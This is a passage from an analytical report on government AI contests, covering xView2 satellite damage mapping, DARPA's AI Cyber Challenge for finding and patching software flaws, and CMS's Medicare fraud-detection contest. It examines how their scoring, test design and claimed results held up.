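| Benchmark | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Winner | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Minor damage was the winner's weakest grade, so improving it would have raised the total most. From these scores, 5 more points of F1 on minor damage would have added nearly twice as much to the total as 5 more points on destroyed buildings, though a rescue team would presumably have cared more about the destroyed buildings. Durnov seems to have understood how much minor damage affected the total. Gerard and colleagues found that the winning entry gave minor damage extra weight in training, then enlarged the areas it had graded as minor so that they overwrote neighbouring "no damage" pixels.

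DIU's web page *xView Challenge Series* reports an "80% damage assessment success rate" for the winners. This is probably the overall score of about 0.8, which is not the percentage of buildings the software graded correctly. DIU also describes the winner as 266% more accurate than the government's benchmark. On the scores above, the winner's total was about three times the benchmark's, mostly because the benchmark failed almost completely on major damage. If the benchmark had done as well on major damage as on minor damage, its total would have been about 0.40.

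### Pixels instead of buildings

The contest scored entries pixel by pixel, but a relief agency usually wants to know how many homes were destroyed and which ones. Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *xFBD*, re-scored the top five entries building by building. The winner's F1 for destroyed buildings was 0.33. Part of the drop from the pixel score comes from converting pixels to buildings, which treated touching patches as one building, but the entries also tended to give a whole neighbourhood the same damage grade. The contest did not penalise merging buildings that shared a grade.

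The researchers then tested whether the software relied on the buildings themselves or on their surroundings. They took images from the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and pasted a single damaged building into a scene from before the disaster. All five entries nearly always missed the damage, with F1 scores of 0.07 to 0.11 for destroyed buildings and 0.02 or less for major damage. Pasted images might confuse software for other reasons, so the researchers also tried the fourth-place network on real damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, and it scored zero on both damage grades. Extra training on the pasted images partly fixed the weakness, raising the network's scores to 0.51 for major damage and 0.19 for destroyed buildings.

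A building's surroundings can be valid evidence of damage. The Joint Damage Scale, for example, defines flood damage partly by the water around a building (*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, 2026). Surroundings are less reliable after an earthquake, when one block of flats can collapse while the better-built one next door stands.

### Training and testing on the same disasters

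The organisers set aside about 80% of the images for training, 10% for the public leaderboard and a hidden 10% for the final ranking. The hidden images worked well against overfitting to the leaderboard. Eugene Khvedchenya, who came third, reports almost identical public and final scores of 0.803 and 0.805 in *3rd place solution for xView2 Damage Assessment Challenge* (2020).

Every disaster in the test images was also in the training images. A model could learn what roofs looked like in one town, the light that day and how much damage a particular hurricane had done, then apply this to nearby streets. Gupta and colleagues had wanted models that would work across many disasters, so that agencies could rely on one tool. The contest could not show whether any entry did that, because it never tested them on a new disaster, as real use would.

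The organisers could have tested this. They added eight disasters to the dataset later in the contest and used them all for training. The extra variety probably improved the entries, but holding back two or three of the eight would have shown how well the entries performed on unfamiliar disasters.

### What happens on a new disaster

In 2020, Benson and Ecker tested how well models assess damage from disasters they weren't trained on, which the contest had not done. They trained two models on eleven disasters and tested them on the other eight, using a split from *RescueNet* (2020), a paper about another damage-mapping model. On new images of familiar disasters, the contest's fifth-place entry scored 0.75 and Benson and Ecker's own model scored 0.74. On unfamiliar disasters, the scores fell to 0.61 and 0.44 respectively.

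Training on more disasters reduced the losses. When Benson and Ecker held back only two or three disasters at a time, the fifth-place model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and their own model's from 0.74 to 0.60. They also found that adjusting the fifth-place model to the overall statistics of the new images, which requires no new labels, raised its score on the harder test from 0.61 to 0.67. The losses vary a lot between models, and some are modest.

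Gerard and colleagues ran a similar test on a single network from the winning entry and separated the two sets of disasters more carefully. They noticed that two of the "disasters" in xBD were the same fire near Los Angeles, so a test that separates disasters by name alone could be slightly too easy. After retraining, the network was only a few points worse at finding buildings and at recognising undamaged and destroyed ones. But its score for minor damage fell by roughly 20%, and its score for major damage by roughly 50%. One likely reason is that disasters differ in the damage they do. Wildfires rarely leave a building partly damaged, whereas more than half of the building area in the Hurricane Matthew images had minor damage.

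On these results, an agency could still have used the winning network to find destroyed buildings. Newer tests on disasters from outside xBD are less encouraging. Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, trained a leading recent model on xBD and tried it on three later disasters:

| Test images | Finding buildings | None | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Overall |
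|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBD (familiar disasters) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Hurricane Ida, 2021 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Pakistan floods, 2022 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Turkey earthquake, 2023 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The harmonic mean makes the overall scores hard to interpret here. In Turkey, the F1 for minor damage was so close to zero that the damage score was too, and the model's 0.25 came entirely from finding buildings. It would have scored about the same even if it had identified destroyed buildings perfectly. The metric suited a contest in which entries did reasonably well on every damage grade, but a rescue team can't use it to judge whether a weak model is still useful.

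The Turkish images were also hard in themselves, because the before-and-after pairs lined up poorly and few of the buildings were damaged. Even a model trained on some of them scored only 0.48 overall on the rest. But for destroyed buildings, the category that matters most, its F1 was 0.67, against 0.18 for the model trained only on xBD. Changes to the model's design helped much less in Turkey, where the best version reached 0.27 overall, than in Pakistan, where one version reached 0.57.

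Durnov's method seems to need local examples too. *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* (2026) adapted it to images of Hurricane Ida and found that it failed entirely to detect damage without retraining on labelled images from that storm. With retraining, its average F1 across the four grades was 0.56.

Some organisers now test entries on disasters that are absent from the training data. In the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, teams mapped damage using an ordinary image taken before each disaster and a radar image taken after it, since radar works at night and through cloud. In *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that teams first competed on hidden images of familiar disasters, then on a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica that were not in the training data. Entries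 were scored from 0 to 1 on how correctly they outlined each building and graded its damage. The leader in the first phase scored 0.513 in that phase and 0.069 on the new disasters. The eventual winner scored 0.182 on the new disasters, and the rankings in the two phases were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.35).

Teams could submit 20 times a day in the first phase, so overfitting to the leaderboard may explain some of the drop. Overfitting can't have been the main cause, because the organisers' own benchmark model fell from 0.184 to 0.021. The task was harder than xView2's, and the two contests' scores aren't comparable. But if BRIGHT had ended after its first phase, as xView2 in effect did, it would have given first prize to a team that did badly on new disasters.

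### Fires, hurricanes and an earthquake

Agencies used the models anyway. DIU lists their use in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, the Californian wildfires of 2020 and several hurricanes. The team combined the most accurate entry, which came first, with the fastest, which came fifth, and spent eight months turning them into a working prototype. Ritwik Gupta, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, told AFCEA that getting the winning code to suit real cases "took a lot of fine engineering". In the autumn of 2020 the prototype provided preliminary damage assessments to Californian officials for at least five fires or groups of fires, and to FEMA after Hurricanes Laura, Delta and Zeta. Neither DIU nor AFCEA gives accuracy figures for any of these uses.

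The best-documented case is Turkey, where two earthquakes struck the south on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, DIU, the University of California, Berkeley, and the satellite company Planet worked with Turkey's disaster agency, AFAD, to map the damage. In *Turkey Earthquake Report* (2023), Robinson, Gupta and colleagues estimated that 3,849 buildings in four cities had been damaged or destroyed. The World Bank, the Red Cross federation and the UN's World Food Programme also used the xView2 platform, according to IKCEST's *How AI can actually be helpful in disaster response* (2023), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

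Once the software had images, an assessment that would normally take weeks took hours or minutes, according to Atishay Abbhi, a disaster risk specialist at the World Bank. Workers on the ground reportedly found damaged areas they hadn't known about. However, the first usable images arrived on 9 February, three days after the first earthquake. Gupta had told AFCEA in 2020 that satellites could view a disaster area within minutes, or at least within hours. Clouds, darkness and the satellites' orbits can delay images, and no contest for image-reading software would have measured those delays.

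IKCEST puts the model's accuracy at up to "85 or 90%" but does not explain how it was measured. The figure means little on its own. In the images that Gençoğlu and Ekenel used, over 95% of the building area in Turkey was undamaged, so software that labelled every building undamaged would have scored higher.

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, checked the maps more carefully at 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres in three Turkish cities. Microsoft and its partners had trained their model, which wasn't the contest winner, on xBD and then retrained it on images they had labelled from each area. Even so, it found only three of the seven damaged facilities and wrongly flagged two of the 31 undamaged ones. A rival model from Google also found three of the damaged facilities.

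With just seven damaged buildings, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 82%. It also matters how the researchers determined which buildings were damaged. For hospitals, two people examined satellite images, and the Microsoft model found all three that they judged to be damaged. For dialysis centres, the researchers used reports from the ground, and the model found none of the four damaged ones. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with satellites missing damage that people can see from the street. IKCEST notes that the xView2 model has difficulty detecting damage to the sides of buildings. The xView2 model also missed some buildings that had collapsed into rubble.

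Getting responders to trust the software has been difficult. Gupta called them "very traditional" and said they would not believe a model that looks at pixels from 120 miles up. Their caution seems reasonable, because the contest never tested the models on a new disaster, and in the check in Turkey they missed more than half of the damaged facilities. But responders may not need the software to be right about every building. When Ramachandran and colleagues used the Microsoft model to pick out badly hit neighbourhoods and counted every facility there as probably damaged, they caught five of the seven damaged facilities, with four false alarms instead of two. They suggest using such maps to decide where to send temporary clinics, but still having people inspect the buildings.

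## Finding and fixing software flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Checking a map of earthquake damage requires visiting the buildings, but a computer can check for many software flaws by running the program on a suspect input and detecting whether it crashes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, built its AI Cyber Challenge around automatic tests of this kind. It ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. The scoring was more thorough than in the parole or satellite contests, and DARPA revised it between rounds. But the scoring still could not reliably separate good patches from bad ones, and outsiders could hardly use the resulting systems.

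### What the systems had to do

Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on open-source software, code that anyone can read, use and change. Contestants had to build a system that would find security flaws in such code and write patches to fix them without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on challenges based on real C and Java projects, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers, finalists and members of the winning team, analysed the final in *SoK* using the organisers' records. They therefore know the contest well but have a stake in its reputation.

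In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the project. In a delta scan, it had six hours to find flaws that a proposed change would introduce. Each scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds data into part of the project. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that reliably caused a crash when run through a harness.

### How the points worked

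DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways to score:

- A proof of a flaw earned 2 points.
- A working patch earned 6 points.
- Correctly judging whether a bug report was true earned 1 point. (The organisers sent out 13 such reports, five of them false.)
- Correctly stating which proof, patch and report belonged to the same flaw earned up to 7 points. DARPA called this a bundle. An incorrect bundle lost points instead.

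Proofs, patches and judgements lost value with time:

Time factor = 0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)

A patch was therefore worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the deadline.

A patch scored only if the program still built and passed its functional tests, which check that it does its normal job. The patch also had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, so rivals' discoveries served as hidden test data. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found would probably fail.

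DARPA then multiplied the points for each challenge by a measure of accuracy:

Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. Proofs that didn't work and patches that fixed nothing or repeated another patch counted as inaccurate. Repeated proofs didn't affect r. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't affect it either, because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

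Suppose that two systems tackle the same challenge, and both are so fast that they lose nothing for time. The careless one finds more flaws but sends in patches almost at random:

| | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws proved | 3 (6 points) | 5 (10 points) |
| Patches submitted | 3 | 20 |
| Patches that score | 3 (18 points) | 3 (18 points) |
| Accurate submissions | 6 of 6 | 8 of 25 |
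| Accuracy multiplier | 1 | 0.79 |
| Score | 24 | 22 |

Bundles, which pair a patch with a proof, widen the gap between the two systems. If the careful system pairs each patch with the right proof, it gains 4 points per pair and finishes with 36. If the careless system pairs its three good patches with the wrong proofs, it loses 4 points each time, its accuracy falls further, and it finishes with about 12.

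Without bundles, though, the penalty is mild. The careless system sent 17 useless patches, and if it had sent 12 it would have come out slightly ahead. A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers wanted to discourage spam while still allowing experimentation. That makes sense for a research contest, but a volunteer who has to read the patches might want a much larger penalty.

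### Who wrote the rules and planted the flaws

DARPA wrote the rules with ARPA-H and a contractor, Kudu Dynamics. It said the scoring should serve open-source contributors and maintainers (the people who look after a project's code). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, advised. In December 2023, DARPA also published a draft for comment, *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview*, but limited each respondent to 400 words.

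The organisers also planted the flaws. They started with a list of projects important to infrastructure and health care, then worked with the team behind OSS-Fuzz, a testing service for open-source code. They made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. Copying real flaws would have risked data leakage, because AI models may have seen published flaws and their fixes in training.

A semifinal in August 2024 tested the rules as well as the teams. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) differs from the final guide in several ways:

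| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could submit a patch | Only a team that had proved the flaw | Any finalist |
| Crashes a patch had to stop | Those from individual proofs | All those found by any team or the organisers |
| Repeated proofs | Counted as inaccurate | No effect |
| Speed | Last tie-breaker | Up to half the points |
| Variety of flaws | Bonus | No bonus |
| Specially trained AI models | Banned | Allowed with approval |

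The first change corrected a fault in the semifinal rules, which had penalised systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. DARPA also held three practice rounds before the scored final, in which both organisers and teams found problems that might otherwise have spoiled the result. GSA recommends such a pilot contest, but none of the earlier contests seems to have had one.

DARPA had a procedure for disputes during a round. If it could not settle a problem itself, it could give the finalists a list of options, which they would have 24 hours to consider before their team leaders voted. This is a sensible way to handle a fault in published rules without letting the sponsor favour anyone.

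### The August 2025 final

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, but the flaws, budgets and AI models had all changed by the final, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

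DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which made the rates for finding and patching them 77% and 61%, and later corrected the total to 63. The 68% patching rate is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's article describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean company, won $1.5 million. The counts below are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, and include real flaws as well as planted ones:

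| | Flaws proved | Patches that scored | Inaccurate patches | Points lost for inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 6 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 5 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 43 | 16.3 | 210.7 |

Theori proved more flaws than Trail of Bits and had one more scoring patch, but came third. Without the accuracy penalty, it would have come second and won another $1.5 million. Most of its bad patches were in one or two challenges, probably because it generated many at once without removing duplicates. Theori also submitted some patches without first proving the flaw. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits never did this.

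Reliability seems to have mattered more than teams' grasp of the scoring, which Trail of Bits had expected to matter most. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. The Trail of Bits system stopped submitting after the third and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's continued and earned most of its lead after that. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had the second-highest score for finding flaws but hardly any points for patches, because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

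An agency choosing a tool should therefore be cautious about the ranking. Reliability is valuable, but the contest forbade restarting a crashed system, which someone could do in ordinary use. The final scores can't show which system would have been best if all seven had kept running.

### What a fix cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, report judgement or bundle as a task. It gives total spending as $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 accurate submissions. The rest may be mostly repeated proofs of the same flaws, since one system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

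The cost per patch is more useful to a buyer. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on computing and AI models and produced 31 scoring patches, or about $3,300 each. This may still be good value, but it is about 20 times the figure DARPA advertised, and it excludes the cost of building the system and having someone review the patches.

### How realistic were the planted flaws?

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by using fuzzing, a long-established technique that runs a program on many altered inputs until something breaks. With good conditions and plenty of computing power, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy to find so that they could test patching. The seven systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, most of them in Java, mainly by using AI models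 to read the code and construct an input that would reach the flaw.

Some planted flaws resembled puzzles more than real mistakes. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and a system could fix them by deleting them. In the delta scans, every change that contained a planted flaw was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the changes without one ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million. A system could have used length to tell which changes contained planted flaws, much as the algae models used longitude, though nothing suggests that any team did.

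The contest also counted only flaws that caused a crash through a harness the organisers had supplied. A flaw that shows one user's records to another may never cause a crash, so it would not count. Many real projects have no harness for much of their code, and DARPA did not score the five challenges that had no harness.

The contestants built their systems for an artificial test, but the systems also found real, previously unknown flaws in important software, which is the best evidence that the skills carry over. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 of these flaws, in ten projects, and found that the systems had patched 12 of them. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so there is no success rate to compare with the 86%. By DARPA's count in August 2025, all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java, and the systems had patched none of the six real flaws in C.

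### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI patching tools the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of the 53 written by Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 26 of the 57 written by a specialised tool.

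Some of the rejected patches treated the symptom without fixing the cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no functional test covered. Another introduced a memory leak.

The finalists may have done better. Zhang and colleagues cite patch accuracy of 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits. But those rates come from the contest's own scoring, which relied mainly on automatic checks, so they don't show how many of the patches that earned points a human reviewer would have rejected. DARPA's guide promised extra reviews of patch quality after the round, and its rules banned patches that merely hid a problem. Even so, Zhang and colleagues say the contest did not cover judging whether a patch is correct. The 43 flaws counted as patched are those whose patches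 passed the contest's checks.

Other scoring choices also fit maintainers' needs imperfectly. DARPA's first draft scored maintainability, based on code style, but the agency dropped this score before the semifinal and never restored it. DARPA acknowledged in its semifinal guide that it would not measure new flaws introduced by patches, and the final's formula did not count them either. A patch lost half its value over six or 12 hours, although the semifinal guide cites an estimate that organisations take 205 days on average to fix a critical flaw. A correct patch tomorrow is surely better for most maintainers than a doubtful one in 45 minutes, though speed matters more when attackers already know about the flaw.

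### Open source, but hard to run

DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that teams could accept prize money and compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Four teams released theirs on the day of the results, and DARPA's *Open Source Archive* now lists all seven systems, along with the challenges and the scoring software. This is much better than what the public got from most of the earlier contests, because anyone can examine how the winning system worked and how DARPA scored it.

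The code for all seven systems can be read, but Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams", because each depended on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They had an interest in stressing this problem, since they were introducing their own solution, a common framework for running parts of the different systems on ordinary computers. But they also belonged to the winning team and had little reason to disparage their own entry. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the framework became an OpenSSF project in April 2026.

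DARPA could have scored this, for instance by requiring each system to run on a single ordinary machine or by giving points if an outsider could install it from the instructions. The final guide required teams to let the organisers reproduce their systems, but only within the contest's own cloud set-up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a separate track with limited resources for small teams that can't spend hundreds of dollars per challenge.

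DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to put the technology to use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each finalist could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project, for finding and fixing flaws in important software and working with its maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million.

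That is the strongest evidence of practical value from any contest discussed so far, since these were real flaws in software that a great many people use. But the inventors were mostly running their own systems. Infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the systems, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Tyler Nighswander, a Theori researcher, said some operators did not see how the systems would work for them, while others were interested but could not get permission. The main success with industry has been a project between Trail of Bits and the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for the project, because device software usually comes without its source code.

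The teams also had to adapt their systems to do things the score had left out: find real flaws instead of planted ones, accept a wider range of inputs, and write reports that people could easily read. DARPA had let systems attach explanations to their findings but gave no points for them.

### When AI overtakes the test

The scores describe what these systems could do in the summer of 2025. Even then, Claude Code, a general tool without two years of specialised development, wrote valid patches for 33 of the 63 planted flaws in the laboratory test. It ran on a model from February 2025 and cost about $120 in total. Its task was easier than that of the contestants' systems, because the researchers had already supplied the inputs that caused the crashes.

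Within a year of the final, Anthropic and OpenAI both had powerful new tools for finding software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can discover serious flaws, and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Nighswander called Mythos "very cool" but said this kind of AI was not new to the former contestants. But DARPA's ranking compared the seven finalists only with each other, so an agency buying a tool now shouldn't rely on that ranking.

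The contest systems may not be obsolete. They are largely software built around general models, so their owners can swap in newer ones. Cybersecurity Dive also describes them as far cheaper to run than the big AI companies' products, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage fees. That difference would matter to a small hospital supplier, but the article's source for it is Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, who has an obvious interest in the comparison.

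DARPA handled the two-year timetable better than a sponsor that sets all its rules at the start, because it revised the scoring after the semifinal and allowed specially trained models in the final. But the basic task remained the same. Systems had to find planted flaws and trigger crashes through a supplied harness, without human help. As finding flaws gets cheaper, maintainers will probably receive more reports than they can check. A contest designed today should give fewer points for finding a flaw, penalise bad patches more heavily, and pay people to review a sample of the patches that pass the automatic tests.

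A sponsor planning two years ahead could announce the purpose and budget first, then set the detailed scoring before each round. Entrants would face more uncertainty, but the test would still be worth passing. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that organisers enter baseline systems of their own. Comparing entrants with a baseline that used the best general model available at the time would show how much the specialised systems added in each round. Boston's restaurant contest also needed this comparison. The sponsor could then drop the flaws that the baseline solved easily and keep more of the prize money for work on real software. DARPA's integration fund was less than 5% of the $29.5 million it had announced for the main prizes.

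## Detecting Medicare fraud: a 2025 contest judged by a panel

In 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, held a contest to find AI that could detect fraud, and a panel judged the entries. DARPA's organisers could confirm many software flaws by making a program crash, but Medicare has no equivalent test for fraud because a false bill can look exactly like a genuine one. The winner flagged providers who had received hundreds of millions of dollars. When they described the results, neither the winner nor CMS said how many of these providers were committing fraud.

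### How CMS chose a winner

CMS called the contest the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off. It opened on 19 August 2025 and drew 259 proposals in a month. In CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026), a summary report, the agency explains that a third-party panel of experts scored the proposals using metrics CMS had set. Each of five criteria counted for 20%:

- relevance and impact
- innovation and technical merit
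- explainability and interpretability
- feasibility and implementation potential
- clarity and quality of submission

CMS also picked the panel's experts, according to LeadingAge (2025), an association of non-profit organisations that care for older people. The agency wanted outside help because "we don't have the capability to judge those ourselves", said its chief operating officer, Kim Brandt (Nextgov/FCW, *CMS launches ‘chili cook-off competition’ to source AI that can detect fraud*, 2025). The contest offered no prize money, but the winner got publicity and entrants could reuse their work in later bids for CMS contracts.

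A panel can judge qualities that a formula would miss, such as explainability, which matters a great deal because an investigator has to justify an accusation to the provider and perhaps to a court. But the five criteria had equal weights, so a proposal could gain as much for clear writing as for a likely big effect on fraud. None of the criteria measures how many flagged providers are actually fraudulent. The panel might have considered accuracy under "technical merit" or "impact", but in the first round it could judge only what entrants promised, because nobody had yet received any data.

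The ten finalists had from 30 October to 1 December to analyse Medicare claims from 2022 to 2024. The claims covered hospices, medical equipment such as wheelchairs, and Part B, the branch of Medicare that pays for doctors and outpatient care. This stage gave CMS a chance to compare the systems' accuracy, but its summary report gives no criteria or weights for the final. The panel reviewed the findings and made recommendations, and on 15 December CMS named Milliman, an actuarial firm, as the winner. CMS praised Milliman's transparent method, its knowledge of the field, and a risk score that took account of the money involved. These are good reasons to think a system might be useful, but they don't show that it detects fraud accurately.

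The finalists demonstrated their systems at an event and met CMS leaders one to one six days before the announcement. The report doesn't say whether a good presentation helped.

Panels can ask for stronger evidence. In a contest on preventing human trafficking, the federal Office on Women's Health gave half the marks for impact. Its judges looked for statistically significant results or, if there were none, a plan to measure the programme's effect. CMS could at least have asked its finalists for such a plan.

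### Why fraud has no answer key

In the algae contest, the organisers could check each prediction against a laboratory count. To do the same for fraud, someone would have to establish whether each provider had committed it. CMS investigated 7,701 providers and suppliers in 2025, according to its annual report, *Crushing Fraud*. Nearly 3 million were enrolled in traditional Medicare by March 2026, Brandt told Congress in testimony published by the health department, HHS (2026). At that rate, CMS investigates about one in 390 providers and suppliers each year.

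Nobody knows whether the others are honest. The known cases aren't a fair sample of all fraud either, because investigators tend to find the kinds they already look for. Fraud also involves intent, which a claim form doesn't record. HHS estimates how much Medicare pays improperly, but that total includes honest mistakes and missing paperwork.

Many finalists therefore used anomaly detection, which looks for providers who differ from their peers and doesn't need examples of proven fraud. An eye surgeon who bills for five times as many injections as other eye surgeons would stand out. The surgeon may be inventing injections, or may run the regional clinic for the disease the injections treat. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*, Adam Hearn, a data scientist at Milliman, notes that a provider can look anomalous just because its patients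 are sicker. A system that doesn't allow for this will waste investigators' time. Missed fraud is harder to notice than a false alarm. A doctor who adds one false visit to each patient's bill may look normal, especially if many colleagues do the same.

The usual metrics, precision and recall, don't work in this situation. The organisers would need to know which flagged providers were fraudulent to calculate precision, and they would also need to know about all the fraud the system missed to calculate recall. Treating every provider not yet caught as honest would have penalised entries for discovering new fraud, which was the purpose of the contest.

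In its overview of the contest, quoted by Nextgov/FCW, CMS warned that detecting patterns is not enough to determine that someone has committed fraud, let alone prove it. So it asked for explanations of why each provider stood out. These help investigators dismiss bad leads quickly, but an explanation such as "this surgeon gives five times as many injections as others" would be just as accurate for a specialist as for a criminal.

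Agreement between two methods isn't proof either. MindPetal, one of the finalists, gave some of its data to an AI agent, told it to act as a CMS investigator, and reported that the agent's findings corroborated its own. Both methods may have flagged the same unusual but legitimate pattern, much as the sepsis models all failed at the third hospital.

CMS could have run partial tests. In 2025 it revoked the billing rights of 5,586 providers and suppliers for inappropriate behaviour, and it could have checked how highly each entry ranked the ones that appeared in the data. It could also have planted invented frauds in the claims, as DARPA planted flaws in software. Either test would mostly have shown whether the systems could find familiar schemes, but it would have given the panel some results to compare.

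### What the $17.4 billion means

Milliman's system gives each provider a risk score that combines unusual behaviour, unusual connections with other providers, and unusual finances. In a statement that CMS reprints, the firm reports that the 0.5% of providers with the most anomalous scores had received $870 million. The data covered a random 5% of patients, so Milliman multiplied by 20:

$870 million × 20 = $17.4 billion of "potential financial exposure"

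The multiplication gives a reasonable rough estimate of what Medicare paid these providers for all their patients. The estimate may be a little high, because the system chose providers partly for how much they received in the sample, and the sample will have overstated some providers' payments by chance. According to a footnote, the figure is based on claims from 2023 and 2024, so it comes to about $8.7 billion a year.

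The $17.4 billion is everything Medicare paid to the flagged providers, including payments for genuine care, so it is not an estimate of fraud. Because Milliman's method flagged the most anomalous 0.5% of providers, it would have produced a list of providers and a large dollar total even if every provider were honest.

The size of the sum also depends on how the score works. The score takes money into account, so large providers tend to rank higher. Milliman's highest-risk tier contains 0.16% of providers but 21.5% of all paid claims, so its providers average about 134 times as many claims as providers overall. Some of them may be running enormous frauds, but a national laboratory or equipment supplier would also have a huge number of claims, and a moderately odd billing pattern might be enough to put it near the top. Ranking by money makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, since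 a large fraud costs more than a small one, but it doesn't make each accusation more likely to be true.

Milliman's best evidence is that its system, using only claims data, picked out providers the Justice Department was investigating. The firm says this reinforces the model's precision, but its statement doesn't include the number of such providers the system found or missed.

Suppose that 40 providers in the data were under investigation and five of them were in Milliman's top 0.5%. A random 0.5% of providers would include an average of 0.2 of the 40, so five would be 25 times better than chance. But prosecutors tend to pursue large sums. In a national operation in 2025, they charged 324 defendants over $14.6 billion in false claims, or about $45 million each. A list of the biggest billers might therefore also have included five of the 40. Milliman would need to show that its system beat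 that list, a comparison that Boston's restaurant contest also lacked.

The overlap may not be fully independent evidence, either. CMS already runs hundreds of models that look for unusual billing, and GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how CMS uses them to identify possible fraud. If one of those models prompted an investigation, Milliman's result partly shows that two anomaly detectors flagged the same cases. Whether prosecutors open an investigation is also a proxy outcome, like arrest in the parole contest, because an investigation isn't a finding of guilt.

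A small overlap would not have shown that Milliman's system was bad. Prosecutors can take on only a fraction of the frauds that exist, so a flagged provider who isn't under investigation could easily be guilty.

### What a 5% sample hides

CMS also gave the finalists data on only one patient in 20, with every relevant claim for each. Alex Moore, writing for the Senior Citizens League, attributes the limit to privacy concerns. A provider with 200 patients would appear in the data with about 10, and two providers who shared 40 patients would appear to share about two.

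| Patients a provider has, or two providers share | Average number in the sample | Usual range | Chance that none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0–2 | 60% |
| 40 | 2 | 0–5 | 13% |
| 200 | 10 | 4–16 | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 50 | 37–64 | Almost zero |

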